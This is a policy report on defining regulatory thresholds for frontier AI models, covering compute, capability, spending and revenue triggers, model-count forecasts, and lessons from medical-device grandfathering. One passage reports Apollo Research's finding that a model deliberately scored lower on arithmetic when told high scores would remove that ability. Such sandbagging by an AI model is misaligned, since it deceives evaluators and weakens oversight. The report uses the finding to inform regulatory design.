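- **Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy**, in its May 2025 version, set a threshold at a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.
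- **OpenAI's Preparedness Framework**, in its April 2025 version, rates a model "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The next level, "Critical", includes a model that would enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.
- **Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework**, in its September 2025 version, uses "critical capability levels". One of them covers a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm on a severe scale.

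A small change in a threshold's wording can change which models cross it. OpenAI compares a model's help with what a novice could do using the tools available in 2021. If it instead used the tools available on the day of each release, each new model might add only a little to the one before. A long series of releases could then make weapons much easier to build without any model crossing the threshold.

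The companies use a series of tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Cheap automated tests come first, such as questions about laboratory methods. If a model scores well, experts probe it by hand, and the company may run a trial in which some volunteers plan a task with the model's help and others without it. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes one such trial, in which people using the model scored about two and a half times as high as the control group on written plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Nobody in the trial tried to make anything. Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, so that it gets a warning before a model reaches them.

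The company makes the final judgement. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer made it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and advises the company's leadership, which decides. Google DeepMind gives the task to internal governance bodies. The maker of a heart valve also runs its own tests, but the FDA reviews the results and decides whether they are good enough, which no government official does for a capability threshold.

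Even so, companies have sometimes moved a model to a higher tier without proof that it belonged there. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. This resembles the automatic placement of new device types in Class III, except that the law requires device makers to start there, while an AI company that takes the precaution voluntarily can drop it when a competitor is about to release something better.

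### How far to trust a capability test

Capability is much harder to measure than compute, and developers generally can't measure it until they have trained the model. That makes it a weak trigger for duties that should apply during training, such as protecting the weights from theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous ability brings heavier duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one. This would be especially damaging now, because governments and the public get much of what they know about dangerous abilities from developers.

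A low score is ambiguous even when the developer is honest. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have used the tools and instructions needed to bring it out. A model may also underperform when it has information about the consequences of a high score.

Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, found an example in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). The group gave models arithmetic problems and a document about the consequences of the results. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got fewer answers right when, according to the document, a high score would lead the developer to remove the model's arithmetic ability than when the document gave it a reason to score well.

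The result makes it harder to read a low score as proof that a model is safe, because a model can hide an ability it has. It concerns arithmetic rather than weapons knowledge, though, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that people dispute whether experiments on deceptive models predict behaviour outside the laboratory. A high score is better evidence, since a model can't easily demonstrate an ability it lacks, provided the answers were not in its training data. Capability tests are therefore better grounds for moving a model into a tier than for keeping it out. A law that uses them would do well to add duties after a high score, and to require more evidence than a low score before removing any.

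Another option is to place models in a tier because regulators do not yet understand them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls this an "epistemic element" and compares it with US chemicals law, under which a substance counts as new if it is missing from the Environmental Protection Agency's list. Class III works in a similar way for new types of device. A model would leave the tier once regulators understood it, so the models covered would change as the technology did. It would be hard to decide when a model is unfamiliar enough to qualify. The FDA can compare a device with about 1,700 described types, but there is no such list for general-purpose models.

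### The company and its customers

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as companies. In their sample wording, the duties apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and say legislators could instead count only spending on computing.

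Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulating AI is more like regulating banking than regulating drugs. Drug law regulates individual drugs because a pill doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Much of financial regulation applies to the bank, because a financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it fails. Similarly, an AI developer might leave a dangerous training method poorly protected, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, and neither fault is a property of a model. Harm could also come from several models working together, none of which would cross a threshold alone.

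Regulating the company would also make it less important to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. A developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or running, with an extra report before a major decision. That would avoid the term "substantially modified", which the state laws depend on but don't define. Regular reporting seems better for a product that changes every few weeks, and legislators could adopt it whatever trigger they chose.

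Spending has some clear advantages as a trigger. It changes more slowly than model design, and officials without technical training can understand it. A high threshold exempts start-ups and lets a small agency concentrate on a few firms. Regulators can also apply it before a model is released, because companies budget in advance.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge two weak points. The first is that a company might divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none spends enough to qualify. They answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham would be obvious. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread. If a model well behind the frontier could help someone build a biological weapon, a rule for the biggest spenders would not cover its developer. They would still want rules for the largest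 companies in that case, but they admit they have no very good answer for the rest.

The sample wording has another weakness. It covers spending on models meant to match or surpass typical human reasoning across many domains, so someone would have to decide which salaries, chips and failed projects served that aim. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a similar accounting problem in training compute. The problem matters less for spending, because a company that spends $8 billion a year is covered however an auditor treats the doubtful items. But spending is a more distant proxy for risk than compute. It identifies the companies most likely to build a dangerous model but doesn't show which models are dangerous.

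Revenue is even less directly related to a model's capability. It depends on how much customers pay for all of a company's products, some of which may have nothing to do with AI. A developer that keeps its strongest model for its own researchers may earn nothing from it. The best reason to use revenue is fairness, since it indicates which companies can afford lawyers, auditors and a compliance department.

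The number of users is a natural criterion for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice or fraud. The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The EU AI Act lists registered users among the factors that the Commission weighs when it designates a model. But one user with a dangerous model may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The count also comes too late, because a model has no outside users before release. And once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can say how many people are running copies. User numbers may help a regulator decide how closely to watch a product after release, but not which models to examine first.

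### Combining triggers

Legislators can usually combine several triggers, and how they combine them can matter as much as which ones they pick. A tier covers more models if meeting any one trigger is enough than if a model must meet all of them.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, used both in turn. The version the state Senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much in 2024. The second condition would have covered capable models trained with less computing. After companies and others objected that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced that condition with a requirement that the training also cost more than $100 million. This would have changed nothing at first, because 10^26 operations already cost more than that.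 As computing became cheaper, however, more and more models above the compute threshold would have fallen out of the tier. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the early version reduced the risk of missing dangerous models, while the final one reduced the risk of covering models that were cheap to train.

Any one trigger is enough under the EU AI Act, while the state laws impose their heavier duties only when both the compute and revenue thresholds are met. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full set of capability tests if either of two things had happened since the last full assessment: effective compute, a measure that accounts for better algorithms, had grown at least fourfold, or six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. This is close to the filter Heim and Koessler had in mind, with a time limit to catch progress that the compute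 figure misses.

The most elaborate combination is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July. It has three tiers, all limited to developers that cross the compute threshold.

| Tier | Training compute | AI spending over 36 months | Revenue over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency and incident reports |
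| Large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | At least $1 billion | More than $50 million | Also a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | At least $10 billion | More than $5 billion | Also assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) confirms in its summary of the bill that a company joins the lowest tier as soon as it starts training a model of that size. For the higher tiers, the company recalculates its totals on the first day of each month and includes its affiliates. Spending counts however the company treats it in its accounts or tax return, so the company can't avoid a higher tier by spreading a cost over several years. Spending on security and evaluation also counts, so a developer could in principle enter a higher tier by testing its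 models more thoroughly, though the effect would be small at these sums.

The July text defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary", and doesn't mention direct control. Read literally, that could exclude an ordinary subsidiary that its parent owns outright. The gap looks like a drafting slip, but it is in the clause that should stop a company from splitting itself up to avoid a tier.

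Suppose a retailer with $20 billion in yearly revenue trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and spends $400 million on AI over three years. California would treat it as a large frontier developer because of its revenue, while the FRONTIER Act would leave it in the lowest tier. The Act's treatment seems right if the aim is to focus on companies that continually build frontier models.

The result is odder for a laboratory that has raised $12 billion from investors and spent it all on AI. If it has sold nothing, it stays in the lowest tier. After it earns $51 million it becomes a large developer, but it can't become a very large one until its revenue over three years passes $5 billion, even though its models might be as dangerous as those of any company in the top tier. Revenue floors are usually meant to protect firms that can't afford compliance, and that reason hardly applies to a company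 that has spent $12 billion. A top tier based only on compute and spending would match risk more closely.

The bill does improve on the discussion draft, which applied its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A well-funded laboratory with no product could have trained frontier models without being subject to those duties. Under the July bill, it would at least have to publish transparency reports and report incidents.

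The July figures are the latest to have appeared in bill text, but a revised bill may change them. Trahan released a section-by-section summary of the revision on 19 November, and the full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision keeps the independent verification organisations that assess the top tier in the July version. Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill.

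## Setting the number and counting what it catches

Legislators who choose training compute as a trigger must also set a threshold. A good threshold depends on how many models will cross it, now and in a few years, and on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to review a harmless one. The first step is to estimate the compute used to train a single model.

### Estimating the compute of one model

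The usual estimate is six operations for every parameter and every training token. A developer planning a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would calculate:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the European threshold of 10^25 and well below the American one of 10^26. The developer would need to train a model of the same size on about 83 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

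The formula is crude but works well for ordinary language models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, checked it against a more detailed calculation for Llama 3.1. The simple estimate was 3.8 × 10^25 and the detailed one 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token would need 4.5 × 10^24 operations to train on the same 15 trillion tokens, less than half the European threshold.

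A second method multiplies the number of chips, their top speed, the length of the run and the share of top speed that the chips achieve in practice, typically 20 to 60%. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of top speed, that many chips would finish the 1.8 × 10^25 operations in about 32 days.

The two methods' estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, and halving the estimate for the example model would put it below the European threshold. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures, so that a regulator could ask about a large gap.

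### Which computing counts

The European Commission (2025) settled many of the accounting questions for Europe in guidelines published that July. As a general rule, a provider counts all the computing that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Computing used for | Counts towards the European threshold? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
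| Writing synthetic training data that is not public | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Training earlier models whose weights go into this one | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is public | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Experiments that help only by teaching the researchers something | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs teach this one | No |

Discarded samples can add a lot to the compute count. Suppose a developer has a 200-billion-parameter model write ten drafts of each training example and keeps the best, ending up with 1.5 trillion tokens. The model has written 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 operations at two operations per parameter per token. A second model that needed only 5 × 10^24 operations for its own training would cross the European threshold if its developer trained it on this data.

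Erben and colleagues would generally leave synthetic data out of the total, though they acknowledge that Recital 111 of the AI Act lists it, because auditors can hardly tell whether a dataset contains any or which model wrote it. The exemption for parent models looks like a bigger gap, because a developer can train a very large model, use it to teach a smaller one, and leave the large model's training out of the smaller one's total.

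The guidelines also accept estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%. An honest report of 9 × 10^24 could therefore describe a model that took 1.17 × 10^25. This matters little for the largest models, but many models are close to the threshold.

The American state laws also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so they agree with Europe on most later training, but they are less clear about synthetic data. In Europe, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the example model, a third would be 6 × 10^24 operations.

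### Forecasting how many models will cross

The EU chose 10^25 to capture the most advanced models of the time. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that such models each cost tens of millions of euros to train and that only a handful of companies made them. At the end of 2023, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had four models above the threshold in its database.

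*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how fast that number will grow. Kumar and Manning began with the total compute used for AI worldwide. One earlier analysis put its growth at 3.4-fold a year, while the training compute in Epoch AI's database had grown 6.3-fold a year. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which gave a growth rate of about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that developers would use 40% of this compute to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

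They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The largest models use nearly all of it. In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, accounted for 90% of the total.

The forecast also depends on what share of each year's total compute goes into the largest run. If that run takes half, at most two models can be that large, but if it takes 5%, there could be twenty. Kumar and Manning drew this share at random from a range of roughly 5 to 50%, filled each size band with models until the band's compute ran out, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

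The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets. The middle columns are running totals, and the last column counts only the models released that year.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
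| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning checked the model against the true counts for 2020 to 2023, which all fell within its 90% ranges. This is limited support for the model, because they had used data from the same years to build it. The result for 2024 is a slightly better test. The model estimated 23 systems above 10^25 and Epoch AI had found 24, though the model's inputs already included the size of that year's largest run.

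### Comparing the forecasts with actual counts

Epoch AI's published list has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that the group thinks are probably below that threshold but might exceed it. The newest models on the list date from about mid-2025, so the true number must now be higher. The count fits the forecast for mid-2025, which rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45 a year later, but it can't be used to check the figures for 2026 or beyond. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the European threshold within months.

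Even the count of existing models is partly guesswork, because many developers don't publish their training compute. For some of those models, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. On models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI used this method for its Claude 3 Opus figure of 1.6 × 10^25, and an error of that size would put the true number between about 7 × 10^24 and 3.5 × 10^25. An official count should be more reliable, since developers know their own figures. *Article 52* requires the European Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

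Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes a separate forecast from investment in the largest run and the number of notable models released each year. Its median forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of about 10 and 80. It forecasts more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 median is close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24, but this agreement is only mildly reassuring because both forecasts rely on the same database. Erben and colleagues were far less certain, with projections ranging from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026.

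None of these numbers exactly matches how many models a regulator would oversee. The database leaves out many less prominent models, and neither forecast counts modified versions separately. But some models above the threshold are never sold in Europe, and the Act may not apply to some image and video generators.

Still, under both forecasts, a fixed threshold covers more models each year. Device law has no equivalent, since a heart valve doesn't move up a class because manufacturers start making larger ones. The growing number of models also puts pressure on staff. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the 140 people at the Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety. If the median forecast for the end of 2026 is right, there will be about one safety worker for every two models above the threshold.

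### Raising the line, or letting it move

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They think the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and would rather have regulators study the 10 to 20 most advanced models thoroughly. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is above the current threshold by Epoch AI's estimate but would be well below the new one.

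The higher threshold of 10^26 would soon be too low. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 24 models would exceed it by the end of 2026, more than Erben and colleagues want. They estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. To keep pace, the threshold would have to rise to 4 to 5 × 10^26 after one year and 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^27 after two. The reviews therefore matter more than the first increase. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the Act contains no formula for changing the figure automatically.

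Better algorithms have the opposite effect. A threshold meant to cover every model with a given ability has to fall as that ability takes less compute, while one meant to pick out the newest and largest models has to rise. Erben and colleagues favour the second aim, and would use other rules for abilities that spread to smaller models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to state the aim before they design the threshold. It also calls for ways to update the number and to replace the measure itself if it stops working.

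Kumar and Manning instead propose tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. For example, a regulator could announce every three months that extra duties apply to any new model whose training run is at least a tenth the size of the largest so far. The median number of new models covered would then stay between 14 and 16 a year (last column of the table), so the regulator could plan its staffing.

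The drawback is that one company's training run can change another company's duties. If the largest run is 5 × 10^26, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and a developer planning a run of 10^26 must comply. If a rival then completes a run of 3 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26 and the first developer's next model is exempt, though it may be just as able to help someone make a weapon. Kumar and Manning say the choice depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or its position relative to the frontier. Absolute compute seems the better guide to weapons risk.

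Erben and colleagues add that a moving threshold makes planning harder and gives leading laboratories a reason to disclose their training runs strategically. A laboratory might, for instance, publicise a huge run to raise the threshold for its other models. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, and Epoch AI could not give a figure for several leading models on its list, including OpenAI's o3. A sensible compromise would keep a fixed threshold for simple duties, such as incident reports, and use the moving one to decide which models get a full evaluation.

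### Weighing needless reviews against missed dangers

A threshold resembles a medical screening test. Lowering the line lets fewer dangerous models through but sends more harmless ones for review.

Take an invented set of 100 models, 5 of them dangerous. A low line sends 40 models for review, including all 5 dangerous ones. A high line sends only 10, including 4 of the dangerous ones, and misses the fifth. The high line looks more accurate, because it makes only 7 mistakes (6 needless reviews and one miss), while the low line makes 35. But the two kinds of mistake don't cost the same. If a review costs R and a missed dangerous model costs M, the totals are:

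low line: 40R

high line: 10R + M

The low line is better when one miss costs more than 30 reviews (M > 30R). If a review cost $1 million, the break-even cost of a miss would be $30 million. That equals the expected damage from a 3% chance that the missed model would cause $1 billion in damage, the figure in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk.

This assumes that a review always finds the danger and leads to a remedy. If it succeeds only half the time, the harm from a miss has to exceed the cost of 60 reviews before the low line is worth having. A regulator with enough people for 20 careful reviews would also have to rush all 40 under the low line, and might overlook a dangerous model that it would have found under the high line.

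Screening models before full review reduces the extra work that the low threshold creates. Suppose that screening a model takes a tenth as much work as a full review, and that 4 of the 30 extra models, including the dangerous one, do badly enough to need a full review. The extra work then falls from 30 full reviews to the equivalent of 7. The risk is that a dangerous model passes the screening and never gets a full review.

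Regulators don't know how many dangerous models a given threshold would miss, mainly because these laws don't require developers below it to look for the dangers that the upper tier covers. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a possible example of a missed model. ESM3 is a biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, and the paper urges the Commission to use its power to designate the model anyway. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would leave the Commission many more models to find and designate individually.

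The harm from a miss is no better known, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate an average. The cost and quality of a review are also uncertain. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that outside evaluation of models is still developing and that evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods. But a regulator doesn't need an exact value for M. It only has to judge whether the harm from a miss would outweigh the cost of the break-even number of reviews. For a model that could cause mass casualties, the harm would easily outweigh the cost of 30 reviews.

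### Checking models below the line

Regulators can estimate how many dangerous models they are missing by testing some of the models below the line. In the invented example, 90 models are below the high line and one of them is dangerous. A random sample of 30 would have a one-in-three chance of including it. If the regulator tested 30 and found nothing, it could be 95% confident only that fewer than 8 of the 90 were dangerous. Regulators can therefore use random sampling to find out that a line is badly wrong, but they would need a larger sample to show that it is safe.

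To find particular dangerous models, a regulator would do better to choose which models to test than to sample at random. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, to catch false reports. The same search would find models that are strong because they use better algorithms or derive from a powerful parent model. Specialised biology models are another obvious group to test, and anyone can test a model with published weights without the developer's help. But a regulator can't use a hand-picked sample to estimate how common dangerous models are, so part of the testing budget should go to models chosen at random.

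If reviews of models just above the threshold keep finding little risk, Erben and colleagues would take that as a reason to raise it. Finding a dangerous model in the sample from below the threshold would be a reason to lower it, or to add a second trigger for models of that kind.

The FDA gets some of this information without sampling, because device makers must report injuries even from Class I products that no reviewer has seen. The state AI laws require incident reports only from developers above the compute threshold. Extending only this requirement to smaller developers would cost far less than reviewing their models, and it would give regulators some evidence of harm from models below the threshold.

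## Rules for devices and models already on the market

A new threshold is easiest to apply to products that don't exist yet. Products already on sale have users who depend on them and makers who followed the rules of the time, so lawmakers often "grandfather" them, letting them stay on the market under lighter duties, either temporarily or permanently. Congress grandfathered existing medical devices in 1976, and the FDA took 43 years to end the exemption for the highest-risk class.

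### The 1976 exemption

Companies were already selling more than 1,700 types of device when the Medical Device Amendments became law on 28 May 1976. The count comes from *Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines, Lurie and colleagues, 2010), a critique of device review by researchers at the consumer group Public Citizen. Congress let these devices stay on sale while expert panels sorted the types into classes, a job the FDA finished only in 1988. The existing devices placed in Class I or II never needed a 510(k) of their own.

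About 8% of the older device types went into Class III. Unlike new Class III types, they didn't need premarket approval (PMA) until the FDA issued a regulation calling for applications. Until then, makers could use 510(k) clearance instead (FDA, 2012).

The exemption applied to types of device, so it also covered products designed after 1976. A company that designed a new hip joint in 2005 could use it if the FDA found the joint substantially equivalent to an older one. According to the FDA's *515 Program Initiative*, the agency began with more than 170 Class III types in this position and intended the arrangement to be temporary. It would eventually move each type to a lower class or require premarket approval (PMA) for it, but the 1976 law set no deadline for doing so.

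### Why the exemption lasted until 2019

By 1990 the FDA had settled only seven of the 135 device types that Hines and colleagues tracked. Congress then gave it a deadline in the Safe Medical Devices Act. According to *Medical Devices* (2009), an audit by Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the FDA had until 1 December 1995 to collect the makers' safety evidence on each remaining type and decide its class. For types that stayed in Class III, it then had 12 months to draw up a schedule for requiring PMA. The Act set no deadline for the PMA requirements themselves.

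In 1994 the FDA made a plan for 117 device types on which it had not yet started work. GAO checked their status as of October 2008.

| Group in the 1994 plan | Types | Moved to a lower class | PMA now required | Still using 510(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonably high risk to public health | 15 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Other types in use, not seen as candidates for a lower class | 27 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Strong candidates for a lower class | 31 | 23 | 1 | 7 |
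| Rarely used any more | 44 | 4 | 39 | 1 |
| Total | 117 | 45 | 53 | 19 |

The totals make the FDA's progress look better than it was. Of the 53 types for which it had required PMA, 39 were hardly used anymore, and the agency had planned to deal with that whole group in a single regulation. Of the 73 types in ordinary use, it had moved 41 to a lower class, required PMA for 14 and left 18 undecided.

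Meanwhile, new Class III devices kept reaching patients through 510(k), the lighter route. In fiscal years 2003 to 2007, the FDA reviewed 342 Class III submissions under 510(k) and cleared 228, covering 24 device types. The FDA's databases listed 66% of the cleared submissions as implantable, life-sustaining or otherwise a significant risk, compared with 25% for Class II. Thirty-nine of the clearances were for types that the FDA had put in its "unreasonably high risk" group in 1994, and 20 of these were for metal-on-metal hip joints. In 2002, the FDA had rejected a petition to move these hips to a lower class. It was still considering another from 2005, and makers could keep using 510(k) in the meantime.

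Money explains some of the delay. GAO reports that in 2005 the FDA spent an average of about $18,200 on reviewing a 510(k) submission and about $870,000 on a PMA application. At those prices, the 342 submissions would have cost:

through 510(k): 342 × $18,200 ≈ $6.2 million

through PMA: 342 × $870,000 ≈ $298 million

The real difference would have been smaller, because many makers would not have applied for PMA. But the FDA was short of staff and had little reason to hurry. Missing the 1995 deadline changed nothing for makers, whose devices stayed exempt until the agency acted. When GAO asked for a timetable, FDA officials said they would deal with the remaining device types as resources and priorities permitted.

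After the audit the FDA started a programme to decide the class of each remaining device type. It would gather the evidence, consult an expert panel, propose a class, consider public comments and publish a decision. In 2012 Congress changed the last step from a regulation to an administrative order, which is normally quicker to issue. The law still required a published proposal and public comment, and it made a panel meeting compulsory, as the FDA's *Medical Device Classification Procedures* (2018) describes.

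The programme remained slow under the new procedure. The FDA's *515 Project Status* lists seven device types that the agency settled by regulation in 2011 and 2012, and 19 that it settled by order between 2013 and 2019. The agency had aimed to finish by mid-2015 but, according to GAO, finished in December 2019.

| Date | Class III types still allowed to use 510(k) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | More than 170 | FDA |
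| 1990 | 128 of 135 tracked | Hines and colleagues |
| 1994 | 117 on which the FDA had not started | GAO |
| December 1996 | About 84 of 135 tracked | Hines and colleagues |
| October 2008 | 19 of the 117 | GAO |
| 2009 | 26 | FDA |
| December 2019 | None | GAO |

The count seems to rise in 2009 because GAO's figure of 19 leaves out device types that were not among the 117 in the 1994 plan, such as automated external defibrillators. No Class III type has the exemption today. Hines and colleagues also found more than 200 old types that the FDA had never classified, and the programme that ended in 2019 didn't cover them.

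Of the last 26 types, the FDA kept 10 in Class III, moved 10 to a lower class, and split the other 6 between classes according to use or technology. The metal-on-metal hips stayed in Class III, and their makers have needed PMA since the FDA's decision in 2016. Two other types from the 1994 high-risk group, including a device that drives drugs through the skin with an electric current, moved to a lower class. The FDA had therefore left some dangerous devices under light rules for decades, and had also left open the possibility of requiring PMA for devices that didn't need it.

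Some evidence suggests that the exempt devices accounted for more than their share of recalls. Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012), in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, review a study of 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009. Eighty of the recalled devices had come through 510(k), and 13 of those (16%) were in Class III. In GAO's slightly earlier figures, Class III accounted for about 2% of 510(k) clearances with a recorded class. This doesn't prove that PMA would have prevented the recalls, since riskier devices fail more often whichever route they take. Another study in the same review found that recalls affected 0.85% of devices approved through PMA and 0.16% of those cleared through 510(k).

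### The case for grandfathering

The best argument for grandfathering is that it keeps existing devices available. Implanted pacemakers were among the old Class III types. If Congress had required PMA for them immediately, hospitals would have had none to implant while the makers ran trials and the FDA reviewed the results. Some patients would have died without a device whose risks their doctors already understood fairly well.

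Fairness to makers matters too. A company that designed, tested and sold a product under the old rules can't now run the trial that a later law would have required before the first sale. A sudden deadline also favours large firms, which can pay for new studies more easily than small ones.

Years of use also produce evidence that isn't available for a new product. The FDA eventually moved 41 of the 73 old types in ordinary use to a lower class, partly because it had learned more about them. Requiring a PMA for every type immediately would have made many companies submit proof that the agency later decided it didn't need.

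All these arguments get weaker with time. A maker may need several years to run a trial, but not forty. The arguments also apply much more strongly to products already on sale than to new ones of the same type. A company that began designing a hip joint in 2005 had 29 years' notice, and no patient yet depended on its product. Congress could have protected the devices on sale in 1976 without extending the exemption to every later copy.

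### Fixed deadlines for European devices

The European Union set a fixed end date for sales under its old device rules. Its Medical Device Regulation replaced older directives on 26 May 2021, a year later than planned because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Makers with certificates under the directives could keep selling until the certificates expired or until May 2024, whichever came first. After that, they needed a certificate under the new rules from a notified body, an organisation that checks devices in Europe.

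There weren't enough notified bodies. In March 2023, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) put the number of old certificates still valid at 21,376, with about 17,000 due to expire in 2024. The EU had designated 36 notified bodies at about that time, so each would have had roughly 475 of the 2024 certificates if they had been split equally. Many manufacturers weren't ready either. The EU cited both problems as reasons for an extension and warned that patients could otherwise lose access to devices.

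The new deadlines depend on risk class: the end of 2027 for Class III devices and most Class IIb implants, and the end of 2028 for the other classes with old certificates, according to *Transitional periods for the MDR and IVDR* by IGJ, the Dutch health inspectorate. EUbusiness notes that the extension left the regulation's safety requirements unchanged. Mondaq's *Extension to EU MDR transition periods finalised* reports that lawmakers also dropped a cut-off date for selling existing stock so that nobody would have to throw away safe devices.

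The same happened with diagnostic tests, which have their own regulation. The EU staggered their deadlines in 2022 and changed them again in 2024, according to *Where can I find the requirements for legacy devices*, a page from Team-NB, the notified bodies' association.

This record suggests that a deadline alone is not enough. EU lawmakers set one before there were enough reviewers to meet it, and as it approached they had to choose between extending it and accepting a shortage of devices. Still, the European system put more pressure on everyone than the American one did. The FDA could prolong its exemption by doing nothing, while the EU had to pass a law, give its reasons and set a new date. The 2023 extension also covered only manufacturers that applied to a notified body by 26 May 2024, so companies couldn't just wait for the next postponement.

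### Older models and systems under the EU AI Act

Under one of the AI Act's transition rules, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (*Article 111*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, as amended in 2026). Providers of newer models have had to comply from the start.

The later deadline covers a large share of the best-known models. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above the 10^25 threshold ends in about mid-2025, so nearly all of those sold in Europe qualify for the later deadline. Many may have left the market by August 2027, since leading developers replace their models within months. The two-year delay can therefore amount to a full exemption for a model that its developer hosts and soon retires.

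Even after the deadline, providers won't have to meet every duty in full. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the Commission's guidelines don't require a provider to retrain an old model or make it "unlearn" data if that isn't feasible. The provider must instead disclose what information is missing and justify the gap. This is reasonable, because a developer can't recreate records it never kept. A future law could avoid the problem by requiring developers to keep records from the day it passes, even if the other duties start years later.

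The Act left it unclear whether a new version of an old model would share that model's later deadline. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), written before the guidelines came out, argued that every version should. The firm thought it farcical for a small adjustment to trigger duties that didn't yet apply to the original. It also pointed out that a company can't usefully document its changes to a model if the model itself is undocumented, and that many of the companies making such changes are small.

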